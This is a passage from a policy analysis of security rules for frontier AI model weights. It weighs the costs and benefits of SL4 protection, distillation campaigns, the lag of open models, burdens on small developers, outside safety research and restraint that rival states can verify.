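
Other assumptions matter less:

| Change to the full set | Incentive gap | Combined value | Detection needed |
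|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.1 billion | $1.30 billion | 8% |
| The gain from opening a site early has run out | $0.1 billion | $0.80 billion | 13% |
| Half the lost business goes to rivals outside the law | $0.35 billion | $1.30 billion | 27% |
| A theft costs the developer $5 billion, not $10 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.30 billion | 31% |
| The upgrade costs $3 billion a year | $1.6 billion | $1.30 billion | Over 100%, so it fails |

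The table leaves out the $100 billion loss to society because it covers only whether the developer will buy the upgrade, and that loss affects whether officials should want it. Of these numbers, officials most need to know the cost of SL4, and a trial of the standard at one or two developers would give a first real estimate.

### An order of action

Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers can reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. They estimate that SL5 would take five years or more, even with active government support, which is later than the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. These estimates are expert judgements, since no developer has publicly shown that it has progressed through these levels.

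| What it needs | Steps |
|---|---|
| Existing powers; can start at once | Draft the SL4 text and try it out; put SL3 controls into the Accord auditors' contracts; add security terms to federal leases still under negotiation; set up an FBI protection team |
| A statute | A duty on every frontier developer; yearly payments for passing an SL4 inspection; record checks for staff; compulsory reports of stolen weights |
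| New buildings and hardware | Shielded rooms, delivery inspection areas, chips with the necessary security features |

The buildings take longest, so their design has to start before Congress acts. If a statute takes two years and construction three, starting both now takes three years instead of five. In the example, each year saved is worth $6 billion to society per developer. A developer that builds to a draft may find that the final law requires something different. Officials can reduce that risk by settling the building requirements first and leaving software and procedures for later.

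Penalties should come last. An inspector who has never tested anyone against SL4 will make mistakes, and a large fine based on a mistake would discredit the scheme. A reasonable sequence is to require SL3 within about a year, reward SL4 while inspectors gain experience, and make SL4 compulsory once two or three developers have passed.

Officials can propose the first steps before BIS's comment period closes in January and before the Super Intelligence Force makes its recommendations around the start of February.

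### Where the levers pull against each other

State laws require developers to publish how they secure their weights, but the NSA may issue its guidance in classified form. A developer that rebuilt its network using classified guidance couldn't describe the result in a public framework. The best solution is for the developer to publish the security level it has reached, the date of the last inspection and the inspector's name, and to share the designs only with the inspector.

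The EU's AI Office can demand details of a developer's defences and fine it for misleading answers. An American company bound by secrecy might therefore have to choose between breaking its clearance agreement and giving the AI Office an incomplete reply. The AI Office could accept an American inspector's certificate instead of these details, but only if it had some say in how the inspector worked.

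The timing of incident reports raises a similar problem. Illinois calls for some reports within 72 hours, while the FBI may want a suspected spy to believe that nobody has noticed. Legislators can allow the first report to be confidential and let the FBI ask to delay publication.

Some levers also create more copies to guard. An export licence lets a developer put weights in foreign data centres, and each extra site gives thieves another place to steal them from. The June memorandum bars suppliers from being able to disable military AI, which may push developers to give the Pentagon a copy it can run without them. If officials want that independence, they should pay to guard the extra copy to the same level as the original.

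### Attackers who turn to methods instead

A state that can't copy the weights may try to steal algorithmic insights, the methods behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways of stealing insights, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier list for weights. Much of the spending on protecting weights, such as vetting staff, checking suppliers and locking down laptops, should therefore help protect insights too. The other six mostly exploit people, for example by drawing information out of an expert in conversation or questioning a former employee, and a cap on outgoing data does not stop them.

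Experts rated several ways to steal insights as feasible even for amateurs, because they depend on mistakes by the defender such as exposed passwords. These insights are highly valuable, since better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief short of chips would particularly want such methods, although they can't fully replace chips.

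A sceptic could conclude that guarding weights merely moves the theft elsewhere. Let s be the share of prevented weight thefts that attackers replace with something else, and r the harm of the substitute compared with stolen weights. With SL4's yearly benefit of $6 billion to society and cost of $1.5 billion, the upgrade still pays if:

6 × (1 − s × r) ≥ 1.5

This holds as long as s × r is at most 0.75. Even if every thwarted attacker switched, the upgrade would be worthwhile unless the substitute did more than three quarters of the harm. Some stolen methods might do that much harm, but only if the thief had the means to use them.

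RAND's security levels for insights add to the protection for weights. The lowest two add little burden. The third adds formal rules on who may know what, a ban on using personal devices for AI research, and closer monitoring of staff. The fourth also limits travel and remote work, and the fifth could mean that staff live on site.

The experts disagreed about whether the higher levels were worthwhile. Those from intelligence backgrounds mostly considered advanced physical security essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was worth the money. Only one of the 20 participants listed AI research as their expertise, so the panel may have given too little weight to the burden on researchers.

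RAND gives the example of a developer that protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second. That combination seems about right for a first mandatory rule. Officials could then push for third-level protection of the few methods that would help a rival most.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

Distillation doesn't require a break-in. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a keen programmer could easily reach, so individual accounts needn't look suspicious.

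The US government later also accused China of copying American AI models. In an April memo, it promised to warn companies about copying campaigns and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). Semafor's *US accuses China of AI theft* reports that American companies had also begun sharing information about attempts to copy their models.

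In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory on the practice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It says they distill U.S. models "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that doing so significantly shortens their development and cuts its cost. China's embassy, in a statement quoted by Eadicicco, credited the country's progress to its own effort and to international cooperation. The accusers have a commercial or strategic interest in the claim, and the advisory's account of the volume of distillation is easier to believe than its claim about how much distillation contributes to Chinese models.

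*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that companies can stop direct distillation fairly easily, but not the purchase of conversations other people have had with a model. China has threatened countermeasures if America tries to constrain Chinese models. A rule on guarding weights gives China less reason to retaliate, because it restricts only what a developer does with its own files.

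Distillation doesn't reach a model that the developer withholds, so officials should put those models first in line for SL4.

### The four-month lag of open models

Stolen weights lose much of their value once anyone can download an equally good model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly from about three months in October 2025.

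The lag seems longer in hacking, the ability that matters more here. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. Both judged a model from the Chinese company Z.ai to be the best open model. CAISI tested the same model as AISI and called it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

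These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and argues that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which would explain the difference. But the post warns that private testers often run open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

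Suppose, for illustration, that the $100 billion of harm from a theft builds up evenly over a year in which no comparable model is free. A shorter lag then reduces both the harm and the benefit of preventing it:

| Lag of open models | Harm to society from a theft | Yearly benefit of SL4 | Yearly cost of SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $100 billion | $6.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 6.5 months | $54 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
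| 4 months | $33 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 3 months | $25 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

At four months, the upgrade is still worth its cost, but only narrowly. The developer's own loss would also shrink. If that loss fell to a third as well, the three rewards and the duty would need 62% detection without public money, slightly more than the audit and test can achieve, or 38% with public money.

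However, the average lag between public releases understates what a thief can gain. Someone who steals the weights during two months of testing before release can get a lead of up to six months instead of four. A spy who stays inside the company can steal each new model and never fall behind. The lag for a particular dangerous skill may also be longer than the average.

Protecting model weights gives others time to prepare. When a model finds thousands of software flaws, several months are enough to repair many of them before every criminal has a similar tool. In tests by Epoch AI, an open-weight model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. The extra time helps little if nobody uses it to fix flaws, so officials who pay for weight security should also fund the repairs.

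How far open models lag behind may itself depend on distillation. If American companies stopped it, open models could fall further behind, which would make the companies' own weights more valuable to steal and strengthen the case for SL4.

### Costs that favour the largest developers

A shielded building costs much the same for a company with $20 billion in revenue as for one with $2 billion. Excluding lost business, SL4 costs the hypothetical developer $1 billion a year, or 5% of its revenue. For a rival with $2 billion in revenue, the same bill would exceed its entire $0.8 billion margin, and it would have to stop making frontier models.

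Defenders of a strict rule can reply that only a few companies develop frontier models already, and that fewer developers means fewer targets. If five developers each face a 4% yearly risk of losing their weights, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. With three developers it is about 12%. But losing competitors is a poor way to reduce risk, because customers would pay more and have fewer alternatives, and a government would find it harder to exclude a supplier that failed an inspection.

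A capability threshold spares companies whose models aren't dangerous the cost of security, though some companies will keep their models just below it. Sharing the cost is better than exempting companies from it. Gekker and colleagues recommend public funding for shared security infrastructure and the same baseline for every developer. A common baseline is fair to large companies but doesn't help a small one that can't afford to meet it. Shared buildings would help more, as long as each tenant's weights stay separate. Otherwise, one break-in could expose several companies' models.

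The flat payment of $0.3 billion for passing an SL4 inspection also favours smaller companies, because it equals 15% of the smaller rival's revenue but only 1.5% of the invented developer's. The six companies that signed the White House Accord are writing their own standards, so officials should make sure smaller developers get a say before those standards become law.

Exempting published weights gives a struggling company another way out, since it could publish its model instead of paying to guard it.

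### Secrecy and outside safety research

Outside researchers find dangerous behaviour that the developer missed or would rather not discuss. Some of their methods require access to a model's internal workings. SL4 would limit that access to a small vetted group, which would rarely include university students from abroad.

Developers can answer that most outsiders never had the weights. They could let researchers send approved experiments into the secure network and receive only the results. Outsiders can also study open-weight models, which are only months behind. Those models are enough for a lot of useful work, but not for studying behaviour that first appears in the strongest models. A rule requiring SL4 should therefore reserve some computing time for outside safety research and let someone other than the developer choose the projects.

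Secrecy about methods would do more damage. At the fourth level of RAND's scale for insights, the company reviews publications and monitors employees for insider risk, and either may make it hard for an employee to raise safety concerns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list whistleblower protection as a security measure from the second level up. Legislators should put that protection in the same law as the monitoring, and guarantee that employees can report to a regulator without the company's permission.

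### Restraint that rivals can check

An agreement between governments to limit the most dangerous AI development would achieve little if thieves could steal existing models, because the thieves would not be bound by it. Suppose five developers pause for two years and keep their current models. At SL3, with a 10% yearly risk of theft for each developer, the chance that at least one loses its weights during the pause is about 65%. The chance falls to about a third at SL4, and to about 10% if the yearly risk is 1%.

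Strong security can also make it harder for rival states to believe that a country is restraining its AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which countries slow each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. For that to work, security must keep out criminals and terrorists but be weak enough for rival states to see progress and interfere. SL3 roughly fits that description, while SL5 would disrupt the arrangement. A government that can't see into a rival's data centre may assume the worst and race ahead, or attack.

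Leaving weights exposed so that rivals feel safe is a poor solution, because a state that can watch a project can probably steal from it. Barnett and Scher think the sabotage arrangement may be unstable and rate its risk of war as high. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI, and they would rather build the means to monitor and stop development by agreement.

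Rivals can check a limit on training without seeing the weights if they know roughly how many advanced chips a site has, how much power it uses and for how long. Training currently takes many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. But a foreign inspector inside the building would be a state-level insider, so the measurements should come from sealed instruments that both sides have examined, placed where they can't access the weights. Giving these instruments a separate room and meter costs far less if builders include them before the walls go up.
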